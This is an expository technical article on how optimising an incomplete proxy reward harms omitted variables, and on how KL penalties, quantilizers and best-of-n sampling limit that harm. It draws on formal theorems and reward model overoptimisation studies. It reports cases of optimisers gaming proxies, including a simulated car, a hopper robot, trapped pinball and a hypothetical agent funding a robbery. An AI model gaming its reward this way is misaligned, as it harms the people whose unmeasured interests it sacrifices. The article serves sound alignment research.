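# Regularising toward a reference policy as protection for omitted variables

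## Omitted variables and the idea of staying close to ordinary behaviour

An optimiser is any procedure that searches for the behaviour with the highest score on some objective. In machine learning the objective is usually a number, the reward, which designers compute from whatever they can measure. But designers also care about things they cannot measure. For example, a video site can measure clicks and minutes watched, but not whether its users end the evening better informed. The reward the optimiser uses is called the proxy reward, while the true reward would reflect everything the designers want. An omitted variable is anything that matters to the true reward but is missing from the proxy.

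Optimising an objective tends to change the variables it omits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". He likened the result to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. This happens because any time, money or screen space that an omitted variable takes up could go to something that raises the score, and a good enough optimiser will make that switch.

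A common protection against omitted variables is to keep the optimised policy close to one whose behaviour is ordinary. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The ordinary one, called the reference policy, might be the current version of a product or a language model before its last round of training. In a technique called anchoring, designers either penalise the optimised policy for departing from the reference policy or cap how far it can depart. The designers hope that if behaviour stays roughly ordinary, the things nobody thought to mention will too.

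### What happens to attributes the objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned Russell's warning into a model. A state of the world s is a list of L numbers called attributes, each with a floor, the lowest value it can take. The human's true reward U ("utility" in the paper) rises with every attribute. Resources are finite, so a state is feasible only if a cost function C(s), which also rises with every attribute, is at or below zero. The human gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and rises with each of them. The human knows only that the robot then changes the world step by step through feasible states until the proxy reward approaches its highest feasible value.

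If the state converges under this process, every omitted attribute converges to its floor (Theorem 1 of the paper). If the process instead settled with some omitted attribute k above its floor, lowering k slightly would create slack in the constraint without changing the proxy reward, which does not depend on k. That slack would allow a small increase in some mentioned attribute j. The resulting state would be feasible and have a higher proxy reward, so the original state could not have been optimal. The argument holds however valuable k is and however small the gain in j.

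The paper's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). The true reward is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a constraint that represents users' finite attention. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include A and B in the proxy and leave out C and D. In the simulation, the true reward rises at first, flattens, and then falls, and this eventually happens for every pair of proxy attributes.

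The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Every floor is 0, and the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a healthy community and hardly any income. The optimiser raises A and B together and takes the resources this requires equally from C and D.

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy reward, A + B | True reward, sum of all four | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 | 0 |
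| (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) | 6 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 | 6.3 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 | 12 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 | 13.1 |

At the starting point, giving up a small amount of diversity raises revenue by seven times as much. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the gain only equals the loss, and beyond it the site enters overoptimisation, where a higher proxy reward brings a lower true reward. The end of the path is the worst part, with the proxy reward rising by 0.14 between the last two rows while the true reward falls by almost 1.9.

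So a limited departure can help even when a full one does harm. If the straight-line distance from the start (the last column) is capped at 6.3, an optimiser that maximises only A + B stops at the best possible state. Any cap below 12 leaves the site better off than at the start. The benefit depends on the starting point. From (5, 5, 5, 5), every move toward a higher proxy score lowers the true reward, though a short move lowers it only slightly. Raising A and B to 5.5, for example, reduces the true reward from 20 to about 19.9.

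Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general version of the early gain. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true reward gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase requires. If the proxy consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state, small enough increases in the proxy also increase the true reward. This result requires an efficient optimiser, meaning one that lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. An optimiser that can also waste resources could severely reduce an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee against the worst such optimiser.

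### How bad can it get?

Theorem 1 alone does not imply that the end state is bad, since the omitted attributes may have been a poor use of resources anyway. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the loss has no limit. For any level u of true reward, there is a set of states that satisfy the cost constraint, ignoring the floors, and reach at least u. The condition is that this set is compact for every u, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the constraint or lowers the true reward below u. The condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually takes the true reward down to u or lower. Diminishing returns are the natural way to satisfy the condition. Under some technical conditions on U and C, the set is compact if the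 sensitivity of each attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the mathematics but disputes how much follows from it. He first objects that Theorem 2 yields disaster only if some floor is low enough, which may not be the case. In his example, a world has happiness x and beauty y, neither below zero, with 2^x + 2^y at most 20 and a true reward of x + y. Maximising happiness alone ends near (4.25, 0), a bad result for a world that started at (3, 3) but a slight improvement for one that started at (2, 2). He also objects that the condition excludes any true reward with a worst possible value, though proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things get.

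Neth prefers a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that full optimisation ends below the status quo. The condition seems to describe ordinary life better, since most things people value are at least partly in place and losing one of them entirely would be hard to make up for. It is sufficient but not necessary for optimisation to end below the status quo. The recommender above fails the condition, since a site with zero diversity and the other three attributes at 5.8 would score 17.3, more than the initial 16. Optimising A and B still ends at 14.1, because it removes both diversity and well-being. Neither theorem covers speed, as Neth also points out, so the harm might arrive in a week or never arrive in practice.

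### Freezing what nobody mentioned

The ideal remedy in the model is a robot that leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this eliminates overoptimisation. The proxy can be defined as the true reward with the omitted attributes fixed at their starting values. Because the robot never changes those values, the proxy equals the true reward in every state it can reach.

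The guarantee protects against loss, but it can also prevent substantial gains. In the recommender example, freezing diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 available units. Revenue and engagement share the remaining 2, and (1, 1) is already the best split. The robot therefore does nothing and the true reward stays at 16, whereas it could have reached 20 if the robot had been allowed to change the omitted attributes a little.

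The more serious difficulty is specifying what the robot should freeze. A designer who could list and measure every attribute that matters would have had much less reason to use an incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the set of attributes to protect is presumably large and unknown. Earlier researchers on impact minimisation tried to avoid this problem by restricting changes to the world as a whole. In 2017, for instance, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed penalising the divergence between the distribution of world states with the AI and the distribution had it never existed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to implement robustly.

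*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that it would not be enough for designers to list every attribute humans care about. The paper extends the attribute model to tradeoff proxies, which depend on all of these attributes and rise with each of them, but may weigh them against one another differently than humans do. The frontier of the feasible set consists of the states from which no attribute can rise without another falling. When the feasible set is bounded, any frontier state, including the one humans like least, is the single best state for some tradeoff proxy. Optimising that proxy sufficiently takes the expected true reward down to the value of that state, whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

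Their example is a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxy is maximised when satisfaction is zero and the kitchen makes as many meals as the budget allows. The recommender example shows how little distortion is needed to do harm. If the optimiser is given all four attributes but weighs A and B ten times as heavily as C and D, it ends near (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), with a true reward of 15.5, which is below the start. The worst frontier states, such as (10, 0, 0, 0), have a true reward of only 10, and by the theorem some proxy that includes all four attributes leads there.

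These are existence results. Cross and colleagues say they have not shown catastrophic proxies to be likely, and some of their constructions are contrived. They also prove that a proxy can be catastrophic even if it agrees closely with human values on all but a tiny fraction of states, but the proof relies on adding a thin spike of proxy reward at the worst state in the world, which training might never produce. In their informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, they add that a guarantee of close agreement at every state would rule out the most severe cases, though they doubt anyone could obtain one. They also note that far more than two attributes matter in a real restaurant. An agent trained only on meals and satisfaction might fund a robbery of a richer competitor, because its reward omits the other attributes.

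### Measuring distance in behaviour

The designers couldn't apply the table's distance cap, because computing the last column requires a list of all four attributes, which they lack. Anchoring measures the distance between policies instead, so nobody has to name diversity or well-being or decide how much weight to give them. The reference policy already produces both at ordinary levels, and a penalty on unusual behaviour applies whether the optimiser is exploiting an attribute that the proxy omits or one that it underweights.

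The usual form of the objective is:

maximise (expected proxy reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the optimised policy, π_ref the reference policy, and β the penalty coefficient, which sets how much a unit of departure costs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, take each outcome y, find the logarithm of how much more likely π makes it than π_ref does, and average over the outcomes that π actually produces:

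KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms, and it is zero for identical policies. Suppose the reference recommender fills 10% of its slots with clickbait. A policy that fills 50% has a KL divergence of about 0.51 nats per slot, and one that fills 90% has about 1.76. If β is 1, moving to 50% improves the regularised objective only if it raises the proxy reward by more than 0.51 per slot. The penalty is infinite for any policy that produces an outcome the reference never produces, so the optimised policy can never produce that outcome either.

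The best policy approaches the reference as β grows, and the protection disappears as β shrinks toward zero. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates the loss of protection with a reference made up of several clusters of points on a plane and a reward equal to how far right a point lies. When β is substantial, the optimised points shift right but keep the shape of the original data. As β falls toward zero, they drift right without limit and the clusters break down.

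The same adjustable penalty appears in the work on fragility. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues consider multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(k × proxy reward) and rescales, where k is optimising power. The resulting distribution maximises expected proxy reward minus 1/k times the KL divergence from the initial distribution. Raising k to infinity is therefore the same as lowering β to zero, and for this optimiser the paper's catastrophes occur in the limit where no penalty remains. A fixed β stops short of that limit, but whether it is safe depends on how far the penalty lets an omitted variable move. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation pressure, such as quantilizers, which choose an action from the top fraction of the options instead of always taking the best.

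### How the penalty entered language-model training

A language model is a policy over text because it assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early use of the KL penalty on such models. The researchers collected human judgements of sample texts and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy toward actions that earn reward, to train the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly. The starting model served as the reference, and the researchers subtracted β × KL from the reward to penalise movement away from it.

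"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three reasons for its KL term, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. The term kept the outputs varied, and it kept the policy within the range of texts where the reward model's predictions were valid. The third reason is the clearest example of protecting omitted variables. In tasks where the model had to continue a passage in a particular style, the researchers asked human raters to judge only style and relied on the KL term to encourage coherence and relevance to the topic. They omitted coherence on purpose because the starting model already wrote coherently, and they expected a policy that stayed near it to do the same.

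*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) calls reward plus a KL penalty the most commonly used objective in practice, and says the penalty is meant to reduce overoptimisation. By that time, the reference policy was almost always the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, and *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still describes the method this way. This choice is convenient because the model is already available and gives an exact probability for any text.

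The same penalty also discourages departures that the designers would welcome. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) addresses this problem for models learning to add numbers. It weights the penalty at each step by the original model's confidence, so that the new policy stays close to the original where confidence was high and explores more freely where it was low. The weighted penalty outperformed the standard one on those addition tasks. But the weighting does not account for what people value, so an omitted variable that depends on the low-confidence steps loses some of its protection.

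## How far an omitted variable can move under a given penalty

How well a penalty protects an omitted variable depends on which policy scores best once the penalty is included. For the KL penalty, that policy is the reference reweighted by an exponential of the proxy reward, as in the optimiser from Cross and colleagues, with 1/β as the optimising power k. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give it as

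π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Here r(y) is the proxy reward of outcome y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that, for the recommender that fills 10% of its slots with clickbait, a clickbait slot earns one unit more proxy reward than any other. When β is 1, the odds of clickbait rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its share rises to 23%. The share is 45% when β is 0.5 and 86% when β is 0.25.

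The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Averaging this over the outcomes of any policy π and subtracting the penalty gives

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The optimiser maximises the left side. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and the last term is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise. Maximising the penalised reward is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence from the reweighted reference, a result that also appears in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024).

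Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes the best policy keep some probability on everything the reference can produce. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) states that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from a model of human preferences or from an automatic check. The usual training algorithms only approximate this objective, so a trained model may differ from π*.

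### Which way the variable moves

Optimisation multiplies the probabilities of two outcomes with the same proxy reward by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. If a fifth of the reference policy's videos at some click rate are misleading, a fifth of the optimised policy's videos at that click rate are misleading too. The mean of an omitted variable changes only because the policy shifts toward higher proxy rewards, where the variable may have a different average value.

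Calculus makes this precise. Let V be an omitted variable and let t = 1/β, so that t rises from zero as the penalty weakens. The mean of V under the best policy is the sum of V(y) π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)), divided by Z. Differentiating with respect to t gives

d E[V] / dt = E[V r] − E[V] E[r] = Cov(V, r)

As the penalty weakens, the mean of the omitted variable moves at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward. The mean of the proxy reward itself moves at a rate equal to its variance, so it never falls. The mean of any other variable rises if its covariance with the proxy reward is positive and falls if it is negative.

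The covariance is computed under the current policy, so it changes as the policy does. Suppose a recommender offers routine clips, documentaries and hoaxes, which earn 0, 1 and 2 units of proxy reward. The omitted variable is their value to the viewer, which is 0, 1 and −5 respectively. The reference policy shows them 70%, 29% and 1% of the time.

| 1/β | Routine | Documentaries | Hoaxes | Mean value to viewer | KL (nats) |
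|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 40% | 2% | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 21% | 63% | 16% | −0.17 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 7% | 55% | 38% | −1.36 | 1.59 |

Under the reference policy, the covariance between clicks and value is positive, about 0.12, because documentaries are far more common than hoaxes. A designer who checked it under that policy would conclude that more clicks meant happier viewers. The covariance turns negative once hoaxes make up more than a few per cent of the slots, and the site enters overoptimisation.

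V does not appear in the formula for π*, so the optimised policy would be the same if hoaxes were worth +5 instead of −5. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, and therefore how far the omitted variable can move, but it does not specifically limit harmful movement.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for language models trained on automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so its record would be the same if the correct and the wrong accepted answers traded places. A change that makes wrong answers rarer in one case would make correct answers rarer in the other. They conclude that no method that relies on this record alone, including regularisation, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing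 correct answers. Extra information, such as human audits of some accepted answers, can distinguish the two cases.

Suppose the reference gives correct answers 20% of the time, wrong answers that pass 5% of the time, and answers that fail 75% of the time. Both kinds of passing answer earn the same reward, so under the reweighting formula their ratio stays at four to one for every β. As β approaches zero, both approach four times their original frequency, which is 80% for correct answers and 20% for wrong answers that pass. Actual training can do worse, since Moya and colleagues also derive conditions under which gradient updates without a penalty raise the share of wrong answers among those that pass.

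### The Gaussian case

If V and r are jointly normal under the reference, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_r and correlation ρ, reweighting by exp(r/β) raises the mean of r by σ_r²/β and leaves all variances and covariances unchanged. Since the covariance is ρ σ_V σ_r at every β, the mean of V moves by ρ σ_V σ_r / β.

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, which here is σ_r² / (2β²). Hence σ_r/β equals √(2 KL), and

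shift in the mean of V = ρ × σ_V × √(2 KL)

For a variable with a correlation of −0.3, the shifts in standard deviations are:

| KL (nats) | Shift in proxy reward | Shift in omitted variable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.30 |
| 2 | +2.00 | −0.60 |
| 10 | +4.47 | −1.34 |

The shift in V grows with the square root of the divergence, so the first few nats move it most, and doubling the shift takes four times the divergence. A shift of 1.34 standard deviations may still be serious if harm begins at a threshold. Suppose outputs are unacceptable when V is more than two standard deviations below its original mean. The reference policy produces such outputs 2.3% of the time. This rises to about 4.5% at 0.5 nats and about a quarter at 10 nats.

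The last row is also less reliable than the first. About 16% of the reference's outputs have a proxy reward at least one standard deviation above average, so designers could examine a sample of them to see how V behaves. Only about four in a million reach 4.47 standard deviations above average. The formula assumes that the correlation measured among ordinary outputs still holds at that extreme, and the hoaxes show how this assumption can fail.

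### Limits for any policy

A designer who doesn't know the correlation can still ask how far V could move under any policy within a given distance of the reference. The identity used for the proof answers this too. Replace the proxy reward by λV, where λ is any positive number, and set β to 1. Since no policy can exceed the optimum, every policy π satisfies

E_π[V] − μ ≤ (KL + log E_ref[exp(λ(V − μ))]) / λ

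where μ is the mean of V under the reference. The inequality holds for every λ, so the tightest limit comes from the λ that makes the right side smallest. Applying it to −V limits how far V can fall.

How tight this limit is depends on how heavy the tails of V are under the reference. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) considers tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². The logarithm is then at most λ²σ²/2, and the best choice of λ gives a limit of σ√(2 KL). This matches the Gaussian formula with a correlation of 1 or −1, the worst case, in which the optimiser is in effect maximising or minimising V itself. At 10 nats the limit is 4.47 standard deviations, compared with 1.34 for the variable with a correlation of −0.3.

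Mroueh states the result for the reward, where it limits the improvement that any training algorithm can achieve. The same mathematics applies to any other function of the output. For somewhat heavier tails, between normal and exponential, his limit has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. He suggests that a reference with fatter reward tails would allow more improvement, but fatter tails in an omitted variable also allow more damage.

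If a variable is confined to a range of width R, its mean can move by at most R√(KL/2). This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the policy can move at most √(KL/2) of its probability from some outcomes to others. Moving all of it from one end of the range to the other would change the mean by R. At 0.5 nats, the mean can move by at most half the range. From 2 nats upward, the bound is at least the whole range, so it rules nothing out, and a direct calculation is more useful. If 99% of the reference's texts are coherent, a policy that never writes a coherent text has a KL divergence of at least log 100, or 4.6 nats. At 10 nats, the penalty alone does not rule out complete incoherence.

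If a variable V is heavy-tailed, a policy can be arbitrarily close to the reference in KL divergence and still have an arbitrarily different mean of V. The average of exp(λ(V − μ)) is infinite for every positive λ, so the right side of the inequality is infinite too. Moving a little probability to an extreme value increases the KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of that value's rarity, and under a heavy tail this logarithm grows more slowly than the value itself.

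The chi-squared divergence gives a limit whenever V has a finite variance, however heavy its tails otherwise. Let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the probability ratio. Chi-squared is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference. The shift in V can be written as

E_π[V] − μ = E_ref[(w − 1)(V − μ)]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most σ√χ², the product of the root mean squares of its two factors, where σ is the standard deviation of V. An extreme outcome that is rare under the reference can shift the mean much only if its probability ratio w is large. Weighted by its reference probability, such an outcome adds about w² to chi-squared but only about w log w to KL, so chi-squared penalises it far more.

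### An event with a probability of one in a million

Means can hide the harms that designers fear most, such as a recommender telling a user how to make a poison. Suppose an event of this kind has a probability of one in a million under the reference. The highest probability it can reach depends heavily on the measure of distance:

- With a KL divergence of 1 nat, the event can reach about 9.5%.
- With a chi-squared divergence of 1, it can reach about 0.1%.
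- With a cap of 10 on the probability ratio, it can reach one in 100,000.

For KL, the figure comes from solving p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] = 1, where q is one in a million. The policy that reaches it raises the event's probability to p and scales all other probabilities down in proportion. The chi-squared figure comes from σ√χ², where the standard deviation σ is about √q, or 0.001, for an event this rare. The ratio cap multiplies q by 10.

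The three budgets are on different scales, so this comparison doesn't mean that KL is ninety-five times as permissive as chi-squared. To compare them, we need to measure the same policies in all three units. The table does this for policies that change the probability of the event and leave everything else in proportion.

| Probability of the event | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest probability ratio |
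|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 1 | about 9,000 | about 95,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 1 | about 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.000014 | 0.00008 | 10 |

To keep this event at 0.1% using KL alone, a designer would have to hold the whole policy within 0.006 nats of the reference, which would leave almost no room to improve anything else. A cap of C on the ratio guarantees a chi-squared of at most C − 1 and a KL divergence of at most log C, but a small KL divergence does not imply any useful cap on the ratio.

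These figures describe the worst policy within each budget, which optimisation would favour only if the proxy reward favours the event. Under the KL-penalised optimum, the event reaches 9.5% if it earns about 11.6β more reward than everything else. If the proxy reward lies in a fixed range, the formula for π* also caps the ratio at exp(range/β). For rewards between 0 and 1, the cap is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

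The limit is weaker still when it applies to the KL divergence averaged over all prompts, as in Mroueh's version of the problem. An average of 0.1 nats allows no change on 99% of prompts and 10 nats on the remaining 1%. On those prompts, an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy could reach about 76%.

### Capping the ratio: quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers optimise under a cap on the probability ratio. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q in proportion to the actions' original probabilities. The base distribution serves as the reference policy. It might weight actions by how likely a human is to take them, as in *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution, and as q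 approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimiser over the actions in that distribution.

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because it drops the other actions and scales up the probability of each action in the top fraction by the same factor. For any harm that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it is under the base distribution. That is at most 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. A policy that exceeded the ratio on even one action would lose this guarantee, since that action might cause all the harm. Among policies that respect the ratio, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward, because it raises the best actions to the cap and drops the rest.

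For rare events, a quantilizer gives a much tighter bound than a KL limit does. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference policy, and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000. Another policy with the same KL divergence could raise it to 20%.

A quantilizer gains less proxy reward than the KL-penalised optimum at the same divergence. If the proxy is normally distributed, a 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.75 standard deviations at 2.3 nats, and the KL-penalised optimum gains 2.15. Lowering q raises the quantilizer's gain slowly but raises the possible loss from the omitted variable quickly. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true reward into the proxy and an omitted part. If the omitted part is never positive and averages at least −k under the base distribution, the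 quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. The table applies this bound to a proxy with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| q | Expected proxy reward | Guaranteed true reward, k = 0.05 | Guaranteed true reward, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | −0.05 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.25 | −3.25 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | −2.33 | −47 |

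The best q depends on how much hidden harm ordinary behaviour already does, which designers may not be able to measure. A 0.1-quantilizer has the best guarantee in the table when k is 0.05, but it is far worse than imitation when k is 0.5.

Carey's informal account, *when to use quantilization*, explains why penalising unlikely actions isn't enough. An agent might choose the single action with the best combination of proxy reward and log-probability under the base distribution. This resembles the KL-penalised objective but lacks the part that rewards spreading probability over many actions. If the chosen action had a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution, any hidden harm from it becomes a million times as likely. With a continuous range of actions, the possible loss has no limit.

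The guarantee also requires that the omitted part of the reward cannot be very positive. Otherwise, large benefits could offset large harms in the base distribution, making it look harmless on average, and selection by the proxy could remove the benefits while keeping the harms. According to MIRI, Taylor herself showed that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Carey proves that if the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation guarantees anything. If losses have a limit but gains do not, either full optimisation or imitation has the best guarantee.

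Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. In Mountain Car, the proxy measured how far right the car was but omitted the time taken to reach the finish. The unrestricted optimiser parked the car on the right-hand hill without finishing. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, the proxy was forward lean, and the optimiser made the robot lean until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score but omitted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the optimiser trapped it there indefinitely.

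The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the optimisers in all three tasks, but only the 0.01-quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Video Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. The Hopper result fits the covariance rule, since the demonstrations with the most forward lean also had a higher true reward. The theorem covers an exact quantilizer, while Carey's networks learned from limited samples, such as the nine runs that make up the top 1% of the 901 Mountain Car demonstrations. The experiments support quantilizing over unrestricted optimisation, but they give little reason to prefer it to imitation unless the proxy is informative about true reward among the demonstrations.

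GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Language model developers do use a closely related method, best-of-n sampling, which draws n texts from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. No text becomes more than n times as likely, because it has only n chances to be drawn. Mroueh shows that, under mild conditions, the KL divergence from the reference is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 10 this bound is 1.4 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a 0.1-quantilizer, which also makes no text more than 10 times as likely.

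The cap on the probability ratio multiplies across repeated decisions. If a 0.1-quantilizer makes six decisions independently, a particular sequence of six can become a million times as likely as under the base distribution, which could make a one-in-a-million sequence nearly certain. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the ratio at 10, but someone must rank whole plans, and the useful ones may be very rare in the base distribution. KL divergence also accumulates, so six steps at 2.3 nats each add up to 13.8 nats.

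*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises two practical problems. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. Designers also need a base distribution they can trust, and a cap on the ratio doesn't help them find one. For example, if one in ten actions drawn from the base distribution causes a disaster, a 0.1-quantilizer could cause it every time.

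## Language models trained against a learned reward model

Language-model developers usually have a reference policy they trust fairly well, because they have already trained the model to imitate good human-written answers. They have less reason to trust the proxy reward, because the reward model learns from a limited number of human comparisons. The omitted variables are whatever the graders value that the reward model failed to learn. For example, the reward model might have learned that graders like detailed answers but not that they dislike invented details.

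Nobody can list these variables in advance, but researchers can measure their combined effect if they have a better evaluator that they don't use in the optimisation.

### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, who would have cost too much. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers set aside a tenth of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score, which stands in for the true reward.

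The policy started as a GPT-3 model trained to imitate human-written answers to a broad range of instructions, and this starting model was also the reference. The researchers optimised the policy in two ways, by reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and by best-of-n sampling.

One prompt in the best-of-n experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are noisy, and with 30,000 samples the proxy picked a sentence about potholes that had a higher gold score than "A sponge". Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly and then fell as the number of samples increased.

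### Where the two curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference, and set the reference's own gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. The paper calls them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. The term a × d matches the Gaussian case, in which any variable correlated with the proxy shifts in proportion to √KL. The term with b measures how quickly the proxy becomes unreliable.

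The slope of the best-of-n curve is a − 2bd, which is zero at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. Substituting these values into the curves gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | a / 2b | e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at the peak | a² / 4b² | e^(2a/b − 2) |
| Gold score at the peak | a² / 4b | b × e^(a/b − 1) |
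| KL at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Suppose an output has a higher proxy reward than a fraction u of the reference's outputs. Its probability of being the winner is n u^(n−1) times its original probability, because any of the n samples could be that output and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the winners gives the formula that Mroueh states as an upper bound:

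KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence from the reference policy is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 samples per answer. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. Best-of-n is fairly safe in practice simply because strong optimisation takes so many samples.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold very close to the reference policy.

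Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and under reinforcement learning a smaller b can move the peak to a much higher KL divergence. With a = 0.5, for example, reducing b from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from about 106 nats to about 560. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

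Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Gao and colleagues show that if the gold score is normally distributed and the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy always raises the expected gold score. The noise only makes this gain smaller than the gain in the proxy score. For the gold score to fall, the relationship between the two scores has to change as the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues compare this with the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in which the proxy also leaves out features that matter.

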